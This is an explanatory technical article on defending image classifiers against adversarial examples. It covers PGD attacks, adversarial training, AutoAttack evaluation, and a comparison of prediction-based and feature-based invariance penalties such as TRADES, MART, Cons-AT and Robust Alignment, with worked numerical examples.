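# Representation regularisation for adversarial robustness of neural networks

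## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the invariance penalty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied case is image classification. For example, an attacker can take a photograph that a neural network correctly labels "airplane" and change the pixels by amounts that most people would not notice, so that the network labels it "truck". The changes look like faint noise, but the attacker has computed them from the network itself. The most durable defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, but this usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. Representation regularisation is meant to make that reduction smaller by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the network's internal responses to an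 image and to its attacked version.

### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little until somebody states what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model. The usual one in this field assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights and can compute gradients through the network. Only the size of the change is limited. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the limit as a set. For a clean image $x$ with $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker may pick any point in

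$$S = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

If the network classifies $x$ correctly as $y$, an adversarial example is any point of $S$ that it assigns to another class. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how to measure it. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files. Under the $L_2$ norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the change, and a common budget for small images is 0.5.

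The $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and the $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allow different perturbations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, far above the $L_2$ budget. An $L_2$ attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, which exceeds the $L_\infty$ budget.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. The choice of attack matters because an attack can fail even when $S$ contains adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack would give an equal or lower measurement.

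### Projected gradient descent

A network with $K$ classes outputs $K$ scores, called logits, $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and large when $p_y$ is close to 0. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

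Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. (The name is traditional; the attacker climbs.) For an $L_\infty$ budget one step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}), y\big)\right),$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ the cross-entropy loss, $\eta$ the step size and $P_S$ the projection, which moves a point outside $S$ to the nearest point inside it. The starting point is the clean image or a random point within the budget.

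In a two-pixel example, the image is $(100, 60)$ in units of 1/255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The two classes are A and B, and the logit of A exceeds that of B by $2x_1 - 3x_2$. This difference is $200 - 180 = 20$ for the clean image, so the output is A, which is correct. The loss rises as the difference falls, so the loss gradient points along $(-2, +3)$ and its sign is $(-1, +1)$. The first step gives $(98, 62)$ and reduces the difference to 10. The second gives $(96, 64)$ and reduces it to 0, and the third gives $(94, 66)$ and reduces it to $-10$. The output is now B, and each pixel has changed by 6. A fourth step reaches $(92, 68)$, the edge of the budget. A fifth would give $(90, 70)$, which exceeds the budget in both pixels, so the projection returns it to $(92, 68)$.

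Taking the sign of the gradient moves both pixels by the same amount even though their gradients differ, which suits a budget that limits each pixel's change separately. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself and scales down the total change when it exceeds the budget. PGD-20, the version often used in published comparisons, takes 20 steps.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

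Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training images and their labels. The inner half is the attacker's: for the current weights, find the perturbation of each image that does the most damage. The outer half is the trainer's: change the weights so that even those perturbed images get the right label.

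Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the inner maximum has no closed-form solution. In practice, the trainer approximates it with PGD, following Mądry and colleagues, who made this form of adversarial training standard in 2018. The attack has to run again at every update, because a perturbation that fools the network may no longer do so after the weights change. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step training needs about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training.

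When Croce and Hein re-tested dozens of published defences in 2020, the most robust were all variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it. Several newer defences were weaker than the original 2018 method.

### Datasets and networks

Nearly all the experiments on invariance penalties use small photographs, because the inner attack multiplies the cost of everything.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training / evaluation images |
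|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 |
| Imagenette | 160 × 160 (a common version) | 10 | 9,469 / 3,925 |

Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette are subsets of ImageNet, and Imagenette keeps only classes that are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has the same number of training images for ten times as many classes. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reached 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

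ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has four stages of two blocks each. In the configuration listed in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), the number of channels grows from 64 in the first stage to 512 in the last while the image grid shrinks. The CIFAR-10 variant in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) has about 11.2 million parameters. WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers and three stages. The "10" is a width factor that multiplies the number of filters in the convolutional layers by ten, as *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains.

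### AutoAttack

Poorly chosen PGD settings make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that the tester does not have to choose them. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising often enough. If not, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. For a wrong target class $t$ this is $-(s_y - s_t)/\big(s_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12(s_{\pi_3}+s_{\pi_4})\big)$, where $\pi$ ranks the logits from highest to lowest. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged but can drive the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using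 a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and a target class. Square Attack makes random changes within the budget, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it can still succeed under gradient masking, where misleading gradients cause gradient-based attacks to miss perturbations that exist. APGD-DLR and FAB each try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and the three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run.

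Croce and Hein tested each model with four attacks and counted an image as robust only if all four failed on it. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.75% under APGD-CE, 44.28% under APGD-DLR, 44.75% under FAB and 53.10% under Square Attack. The combined figure was 44.04%, lower than under any single attack because the attacks succeed on partly different images. This was three points below the 47.04% originally reported, a modest drop compared with others in the study, which exceeded ten points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models.

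### The price in clean accuracy

In their ICLR 2025 slides for *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen illustrate the trade-off with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Standard training gave 94.17% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% on attacked images. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 50.04% but lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly 12 points, to 82.45%.

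The slide does not name the attack behind the 50.04% figure. The paper behind the slides reports 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% under AutoAttack for adversarial training with the same architecture and dataset, so the slide's figure does not match AutoAttack. A PGD attack is more likely, judging by the size of the number. The slide's pair of figures is good evidence of the trade-off but should not be compared directly with AutoAttack results.

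Other networks show the same pattern. In *Feature Purification* (2020), a ResNet-34 trained without adversarial examples scored 93.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under every attack in the comparison. Adversarial training from random weights raised robust accuracy to between 42.3% and 61.4%, depending on the attacker, but lowered clean accuracy to between 64.3% and 82.3%. Suzuki and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 85.57% for AWP, a strong variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights, compared with 95.37% for a network with standard training.

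These figures are for moderately sized networks trained on the original images only. Larger networks and extra data have since changed both. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, the fourth-placed CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. It used a far larger network, trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. A better loss function might improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy without the larger network or extra data.

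### Representations, cosine distance and batch normalisation

A network can be split in two at any internal layer. Suzuki and colleagues write this as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ maps an image $x$ to a vector of activations $z = h(x)$ and $g$ maps $z$ to logits. The vector $z$ is called the representation, or the features. The split is usually at the penultimate layer, just before the logits. In a ResNet-18, this representation has 512 numbers, each the average of one of the last stage's channels over all spatial positions.

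A common measure of how far two representations differ is the cosine distance,

$$D(z, z') = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ it is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so the distance between $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ is 0.

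Most networks in this literature also contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other layers. For each channel, the layer computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of an activation $u$ over the current batch of training images, standardises the activation and then applies a learned scale $a$ and shift $b$:

$$\hat u = \frac{u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}}, \qquad v = a\hat u + b,$$

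with $\kappa$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a batch holds two activations, 2 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 2, so they become $-1$ and $+1$; a scale of 3 and a shift of 1 then give $-2$ and $4$. During training, each image's output thus depends on the other images in the batch, which becomes important once clean and attacked images share one. At test time the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ that it has accumulated in training.

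### The plain invariance penalty

Write $x'$ for the attacked version of $x$. The plain form of representation regularisation minimises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \gamma\, D\big(h_\theta(x), h_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the adversarial classification loss from before. The second is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which plain adversarial training leaves out. The third is the invariance penalty, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Some versions also weight the first two terms, and a related family of penalties compares predictions instead of features. The classification terms are necessary because a network that mapped every image to the same vector would have zero penalty but could not tell classes apart.

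The hope behind the penalty comes from the structure of the network. Everything after the cut depends on the image only through $z$, so if the attack cannot move $z$, it cannot change the label. A small movement is also safe when $g$ is a linear layer with logits $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$. An attack that shifts the representation from $z$ to $z'$ changes the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ by $(w_y - w_j)\cdot(z' - z)$, which is at most $\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|z' - z\|$ in size. The label survives as long as

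$$\|z' - z\| < \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|} \quad \text{for every rival } j,$$

with the logits taken at the clean image. Robust accuracy could then approach clean accuracy, and the clean loss term would hold clean accuracy up.

The inequality also shows how the penalty can fail to improve robustness. Halving all the features would halve the left-hand side, but it would also halve the leads on the right (ignoring biases), so robustness would not improve. Cosine distance ignores length, so shrinking the features does not lower a penalty based on it. However, the network can still lower the penalty by bringing the features of different classes closer together, which also reduces the leads. The penalty also acts only on the perturbations that PGD finds in training.

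Some direct evidence suggests that features are a sensible place to intervene. *LAFEAT*, a 2021 paper on attacks that exploit internal layers, takes a WideResNet-32-10 trained in the standard way and compares its most active channels on clean and attacked airplane images. The attack scrambled features across the whole network, and the final outputs were wrong. The comparison covers one network and one class, so it is only an illustration of the problem.

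*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) provides better evidence for the penalty itself. Its attacker shifts or rotates the image instead of altering pixel values. On CIFAR-10, adding an invariance regulariser to standard and adversarial training cut the error on such worst-case images by a fifth in relative terms, for the same computing budget. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust training also raised accuracy on the ordinary test set, so there was no trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to pixel perturbations, because an $L_\infty$ attacker can change 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, whereas three numbers describe a shift and a rotation.

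## Choosing what to hold constant: predictions or internal features

The plain invariance penalty compares a network's features for a clean image with its features for the attacked version. Most of the better-known methods compare the outputs instead. Here $p(x)$ denotes the class probabilities the network assigns to an image $x$, with entries $p_k(x)$, and $x'$ is the attacked version as before.

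### Penalties on predictions

TRADES, a standard baseline, starts from a way of counting errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the share of images for which some point within the budget gets the wrong label. Some of these images are wrong without any attack, and their share is the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$. The network classifies the rest correctly until a perturbation within the budget changes the answer, and their share is the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$. The groups do not overlap, so

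$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

For example, Waseda and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error was therefore 16.23%, its robust error at least 57.58%, and its boundary error at least 41.35%. Most of the images it misclassified under attack were ones it classified correctly when unperturbed.

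A count of errors has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the counts with smooth losses and proved, for two classes, that the result bounds the robust error from above. The version for more classes, as Yang, Kong and Kim write it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, is

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

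The cross-entropy term uses only the clean image and lowers the natural error. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence stands in for the boundary error. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the network outputs $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for the clean image and $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ for the attacked one, the divergence is 0.21. A larger $\lambda$ buys more robustness at the price of clean accuracy. (In the original two-class formula $\lambda$ sits in a denominator and works the other way round.)

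TRADES also changes the attack. The inner loop maximises the divergence over perturbations, so it needs no label. The attack starts from a random point near the clean image, because at the clean image the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

The true label enters TRADES only through the clean image. When the network gets the clean image wrong, the penalty still pulls the attacked prediction towards that wrong answer. MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training), which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, handles such images differently. Its loss is

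$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second grows with the highest probability given to any wrong class. When the first class is correct, outputs of $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ have the same cross-entropy, but their second terms are 0.51 and 0.29. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ gives the KL penalty more weight on images whose true class has a low probability. The weight is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 0.8 when it is 0.2.

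MART enforces agreement between the clean and attacked predictions most strongly where the clean prediction is wrong. Because its classification loss trains the attacked prediction towards the correct label, the penalty can move the clean prediction in the same direction. The disadvantage is that clean images have no classification loss of their own, so their only training signal comes through a penalty that fades as the network becomes confident.

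Yang, Kong and Kim instead weight the penalty by $1 - p_y(x')$, which is larger for images whose attacked version gets a low probability for the true class. MART would give little weight to an image that is easy to classify when clean, even if it is vulnerable to attack. They derive their weighting from an upper bound on the robust error and note that MART has no such derivation.

Cons-AT leaves the clean prediction out of the penalty altogether. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, make two augmented copies of each training image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for instance by cropping or mirroring it. They attack each copy separately and penalise disagreement between the two attacked predictions:

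$$L\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x_1')\,\|\,p(x_2')\big), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

with $m = (p+q)/2$. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, which suits a comparison in which neither side is the reference. The reasoning, as Wang, Ye and colleagues explain in *Robust Alignment* (2026), is that the class most easily confused with an image is a property of the image. If an attack turns a cat into a dog, it should also tend to turn the mirrored cat into a dog, and a network that answers "dog" for one copy and "frog" for the other has probably memorised details of the training images.

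Tack and colleagues designed Cons-AT to reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Cons-AT can therefore be useful even if it barely narrows the gap between clean and attacked predictions. The model can make the same wrong prediction for two attacked copies of an image, and only the classification term would correct that error.

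### Equal features and equal predictions

A penalty on predictions lets the internal features change as long as the output probabilities stay the same. A feature penalty is stricter. Equal features always give equal predictions, because the final part of the network, $g$, takes only the features as input.

The reverse does not hold, because $g$ discards information. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, $g$ is a linear layer from 512 features to 10 logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a change in the features leaves every probability unchanged if it satisfies nine linear equations. With 512 unknowns, the solutions form a space of at least 503 dimensions. Changes within that space do not affect the output, but a feature penalty still applies to them.

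A classifier with two features makes this concrete. Let the logits of classes A and B be

$$s_A = z_1 + z_2, \qquad s_B = 1 + z_2.$$

A's lead over B is $z_1 - 1$, since $z_2$ cancels. A clean image has features $(3, 4)$, so A leads by 2. If an attack moves the features to $(3, 0)$, the lead is still 2 and no probability changes. But the cosine distance between the two feature vectors is 0.4, so the penalty would be substantial.

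Now suppose the attack moves the features to $(0.9, 1.2)$. This vector points in the same direction as $(3, 4)$, so the cosine distance is 0, but A's lead is now $-0.1$ and the label changes to B. A cosine distance of zero does not guarantee the same prediction, as equal features would, because the constant 1 in $s_B$ does not shrink with the features. The classification loss on the attacked image has to penalise this error.

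The network may still need $z_2$ to recognise other classes. If we add a class C with logit $s_C = 2z_2 - 3$, an image with features $(1, 6)$ has logits 7, 7 and 9, and the network correctly classifies it as C because $z_2$ is high. Removing $z_2$ would make the network more invariant and lower the feature penalty, but the network could no longer recognise C, so its clean accuracy would fall. The table compares the penalties for the image with clean features $(3, 4)$.

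| Features after the attack | Cosine distance | KL divergence, classes A and B | KL divergence, classes A, B and C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | A (unchanged) |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | B (changed) |

With three classes, the prediction penalty also penalises the harmless attack. Moving the features to $(3, 0)$ raises the probability of the correct class from 0.79 to 0.88, mostly because C becomes much less likely. But the KL divergence is 0.32, close to the 0.39 for the attack that succeeds. Robust accuracy only requires the top class to stay the same, so keeping the probabilities equal is stricter than necessary, and keeping the features equal is stricter still.

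One reason to choose the stricter penalty is how the KL divergence behaves when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training at larger scale, argues that classes with near-zero probability account for a dominant share of the TRADES penalty. Suppose there are 1,001 classes, and the correct class has a probability of 0.6 both before and after the attack. Each of the other 1,000 has a probability of 0.0004 before the attack. If half of them rise to 0.0006 and half fall to 0.0002, the divergence is 0.058, all of it from these unlikely classes. *THAT* instead uses a contrastive loss on the inner product of feature vectors, in which the largest features count most.

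Feature penalties can also be applied at several depths of the network and do not need a fixed set of classes, which makes them useful for image encoders whose classifier is added later. Waseda and colleagues report that penalising representations can reduce the trade-off more than penalising logits, so they built AR-AT on representations. Adversarial logit pairing, an older method, penalises logits. The two-feature example shows that feature invariance is unnecessary, but training with an unnecessary constraint can still work better if the constraint gives a more informative gradient. The layer to constrain can therefore be chosen by tuning.

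### Alignment and exclusion

Keeping features close is a poor goal on its own, because a network can lower a feature penalty by drawing different classes together. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets two criteria. The features of an image and its attacked version should be close (alignment), and the features of images from different classes should be far apart (exclusion).

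They first measured features in ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART. Cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) was mostly between 0.85 and 0.99 for clean images and their attacked versions. For images of different classes it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, but it exceeded 0.6 for some pairs. The networks therefore had room to improve on both criteria, including those trained with an explicit penalty on predictions.

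For exclusion, Zhou and colleagues pair each image $x$ of class $y$ with an image $x^o$ of another class. They run a targeted attack on $x^o$: PGD steps that *lower* the loss for class $y$, so that the network mistakes $x^o$ for a member of that class. Searching the batch for an image that the network already confuses with $x$ is the obvious alternative, but on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 this kind of search failed at least 60% of the time. Let $k$ and $k^o$ be the classes that the network predicts for $x$ and $x^o$. The added loss is

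$$\mathbb{1}[k = k^o]\left(\alpha\sqrt{\bar p_k(x)\,p_k(x^o)} + (1-\alpha)\sqrt{p_k(x)\,\bar p_k(x^o)}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k = k^o]$ is 1 when the predictions coincide and 0 otherwise, and a bar marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. If the network gives class $k$ a probability of 0.9 for $x$ and 0.4 for $x^o$, the loss is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Reducing the 0.4 to 0.1 halves it.

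The parameter $\alpha$ determines which image's prediction the loss changes. A symmetric loss would also reduce the 0.9, pushing a correctly classified image away from its own class and possibly into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which changes only the impostor's prediction. They state exclusion as a property of features, but the loss acts on probabilities.

They align features with "reverse attention" instead of a penalty. This multiplies each feature by the weight that the last layer gives it for one particular class. In training this is the true class, so a clean image and its attacked version get the same multipliers and their features become more alike. At test time the true class is unknown, so the network uses its provisional prediction. An attack that changes this prediction therefore also changes the multipliers.

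The combined method's reported robustness should be treated with caution. Added to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the method gave 85.10% clean accuracy and 89.03% accuracy under PGD. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the clean image is within the perturbation budget, so the attack must have been failing. When Zhou and colleagues adapted PGD to target the network's provisional output as well as its final one, accuracy fell to 54.43%. The evidence for exclusion alone is more credible. Adding that term to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 78.92% to 80.77%, accuracy under PGD by 5.8 points, and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 2.3 points. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a different loss, the smaller gain is the safer estimate of the improvement in robustness.

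### The case against too much invariance

Exclusion limits invariance between images in the training set. A more general objection is that a network can become insensitive to changes that alter what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in the TRADES paper. Their inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of length $\varepsilon$, and the true label alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that knows the intervals has no natural error. But every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of an interval with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change the output, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" for every input is perfectly invariant. Its boundary error is zero and its natural error is 50%, so its robust error is also 50%, lower than that of the accurate classifier. The solution that minimises the TRADES loss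 tends to the accurate classifier as the penalty weakens and to the constant one as the penalty strengthens.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that real networks can make the same prediction even when nearly everything visible in an image changes. They used an invertible network, whose input can be rebuilt exactly from its outputs, and divided those outputs into the logits and everything else. They then combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from an unrelated image and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the unrelated image but had exactly the same logits as the first. They identified ordinary cross-entropy training as one cause, since it does not require a network to use all the evidence about the class. The problem can therefore arise without an invariance penalty, though such a penalty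 could make it worse.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues showed that the objection also applies to perturbations within the budget. They made small changes to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so that people read a different digit while a robust network kept its original answer. Some of the networks had a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget could change their output. The proof held for the altered images, so the networks kept answers that were now wrong. The study also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more vulnerable to changes that alter the digit but not the network's answer.

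On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the invariance penalty is more likely to do harm by removing useful features, like $z_2$ in the three-class example, than by forcing one label onto images that belong to different classes. Forcing one label is a greater risk on MNIST, where budgets are often about ten times as large and a few strokes in black and white can turn one digit into another. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that images of different classes in several common datasets usually lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. At that distance, the allowed perturbations of images from different classes do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on all of these images. The measurement covers only the images in the datasets, so ambiguous images could still lie between them.

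### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues make the strongest form of the objection. They argue that a network's predicted label should stay constant under attack while its internal response should change with the input. They attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to training that suppresses this change.

Among earlier methods, GAIRAT and MAIL give images near the decision boundary more weight in training, whereas MMA and HAT reduce the perturbations or margins of such images. Wang and colleagues started with an experiment on these images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a PGD attack, and defined a boundary sample as an image that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget (0.8/255) can flip. In further runs, they limited the perturbation of boundary samples to 0.8/255 or removed it entirely. Robust accuracy hardly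 changed, and clean accuracy improved when they chose the perturbation well. Doing the same to all the other correctly classified images severely reduced robustness.

They infer that the network learns nothing useful from full-strength attacks on boundary samples, and that these attacks only complicate the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that there are few such samples. In their results for ordinary adversarial training, accuracy falls 31 points, from 82.92% on clean test images to 51.81% under a ten-step PGD attack with the full budget. If accuracy falls linearly with the budget, a tenth of the budget accounts for about 3 points. The experiment would then have changed the treatment of roughly 3% of the images in one case and 80% in the other, so a large difference in robustness is unsurprising. The improvement in clean accuracy is harder to explain this way, and it supports the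 practical advice to attack boundary samples more gently.

The formal target is their Definition 1. Let $h_\xi(x)$ be the representation after layer $\xi$ and $\Delta = x' - x$ the perturbation. Robust Alignment requires, for every layer and every $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$h_\xi(x + \mu\Delta) - h_\xi(x) = \mu\,\big(h_\xi(x') - h_\xi(x)\big).$$

As the image moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x'$, the features must also move in a straight line at a constant rate. If they are $(3, 4)$ for the clean image and $(3, 0)$ for the attacked one, they must be $(3, 2)$ halfway. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. In a ReLU network, the condition means that no unit switches on or off along the way.

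Wang and colleagues present Robust Alignment as an alternative to forcing different inputs into similar representations, but their definition includes strict invariance as a special case. If the representation is constant between $x$ and $x'$, both sides of the equation are zero and the definition holds. The equation constrains the shape of the path that the features take but sets no minimum on how far they move.

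Definition 1 places no upper limit either. Any linear classifier satisfies it exactly, including the two-pixel classifier from the worked PGD example, whose prediction changed from A to B after three steps. Wang and colleagues add in words that the label must not change, but that condition is ordinary robustness and is separate from the equation. Definition 1 alone allows both a network that ignores its input and one that has no robustness.

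They describe the definition as a concept that training cannot optimise directly. In its place they use a regulariser called DICAR (Domain Interpolation Consistency Adversarial Regularization). As in Cons-AT, it begins with two augmented copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ of an image and their attacked versions. It then blends the two attacked images pixel by pixel and compares the prediction for the blend with the same blend of the clean predictions:

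$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta x_1' + (1-\beta)x_2'\big)\,\Big\|\,\beta\,p(x_1) + (1-\beta)\,p(x_2)\Big).$$

If one copy is a mirror image of the other and $\beta = 0.5$, the blended image looks like a double exposure. If the clean predictions for the two copies are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.7, 0.3)$, the target for the blended image is their average, $(0.8, 0.2)$.

DICAR compares only predictions, whereas Definition 1 concerns every hidden layer. The DICAR loss could be zero even if the network's hidden features changed, as long as the last layer cancelled out the changes. The target also consists entirely of clean predictions, so any effect of the attack on the output raises the loss. When $\beta = 1$, for example, the expression becomes $\mathrm{JS}(p(x_1')\,\|\,p(x_1))$, a symmetric version of the TRADES penalty. Wang and colleagues draw $\beta$ from a Beta distribution with both parameters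 equal to 0.75, which favours values near 0 and 1. About 28% of draws fall within 0.1 of either end, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. A good part of DICAR therefore penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, as earlier methods do.

Wang and colleagues support DICAR with a theorem. For a vanishingly small attack, it equates the loss with the square of

$$\sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{\hat\beta - \hat\beta^k}{k!}\,\big\langle \partial^k f(x),\, \Delta^{\otimes k}\big\rangle, \qquad \hat\beta = 1 - \beta,$$

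where $\partial^k f$ collects the derivatives of order $k$ and $\Delta^{\otimes k}$ the products of $k$ entries of $\Delta$. They describe this as regularising the derivatives of all orders, but the sum starts at $k = 2$. The first derivative, which governs the response to a small perturbation, drops out because its coefficient is $\hat\beta - \hat\beta = 0$. The function $f(x) = 100x$ is as steep as anyone could want for an attack, and the sum is zero for it.

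The meaning of $\Delta$ also changes between the statement, where it is the adversarial perturbation $x' - x$, and the proof. The proof adapts an earlier result on blending pairs of images, in which $\Delta$ is the difference between the two images, here $x_2 - x_1$. It then lets the attack shrink to zero. This shows that DICAR favours linear behaviour between two augmented copies of an image, but it does not establish the linear behaviour along the attack that Definition 1 requires.

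A separate theorem about consistency penalties in general uses a simplified problem with two classes, in which each data point is a class centre plus random noise in $d$ dimensions. One labelled example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. On the order of $\sqrt{d}$ additional unlabelled points can close this gap if the learner assigns them provisional labels and trains on those. The theorem requires these points to be new and independent, but Wang and colleagues approximate them with augmented copies of the training images, which supply far less new information.

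The complete method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training), combines DICAR with the gentler treatment of boundary samples. At each update, it first attacks an image with a tenth of the budget. If the network classifies the result correctly, the classification loss uses the full-strength attack. Otherwise it uses the weak attack, which is also what happens for most images that the network misclassifies without an attack. DICAR applies only to images whose clean version the network classifies correctly. A variant called RAAT++ uses MART's classification loss instead and adds its KL penalty, so it explicitly penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions.

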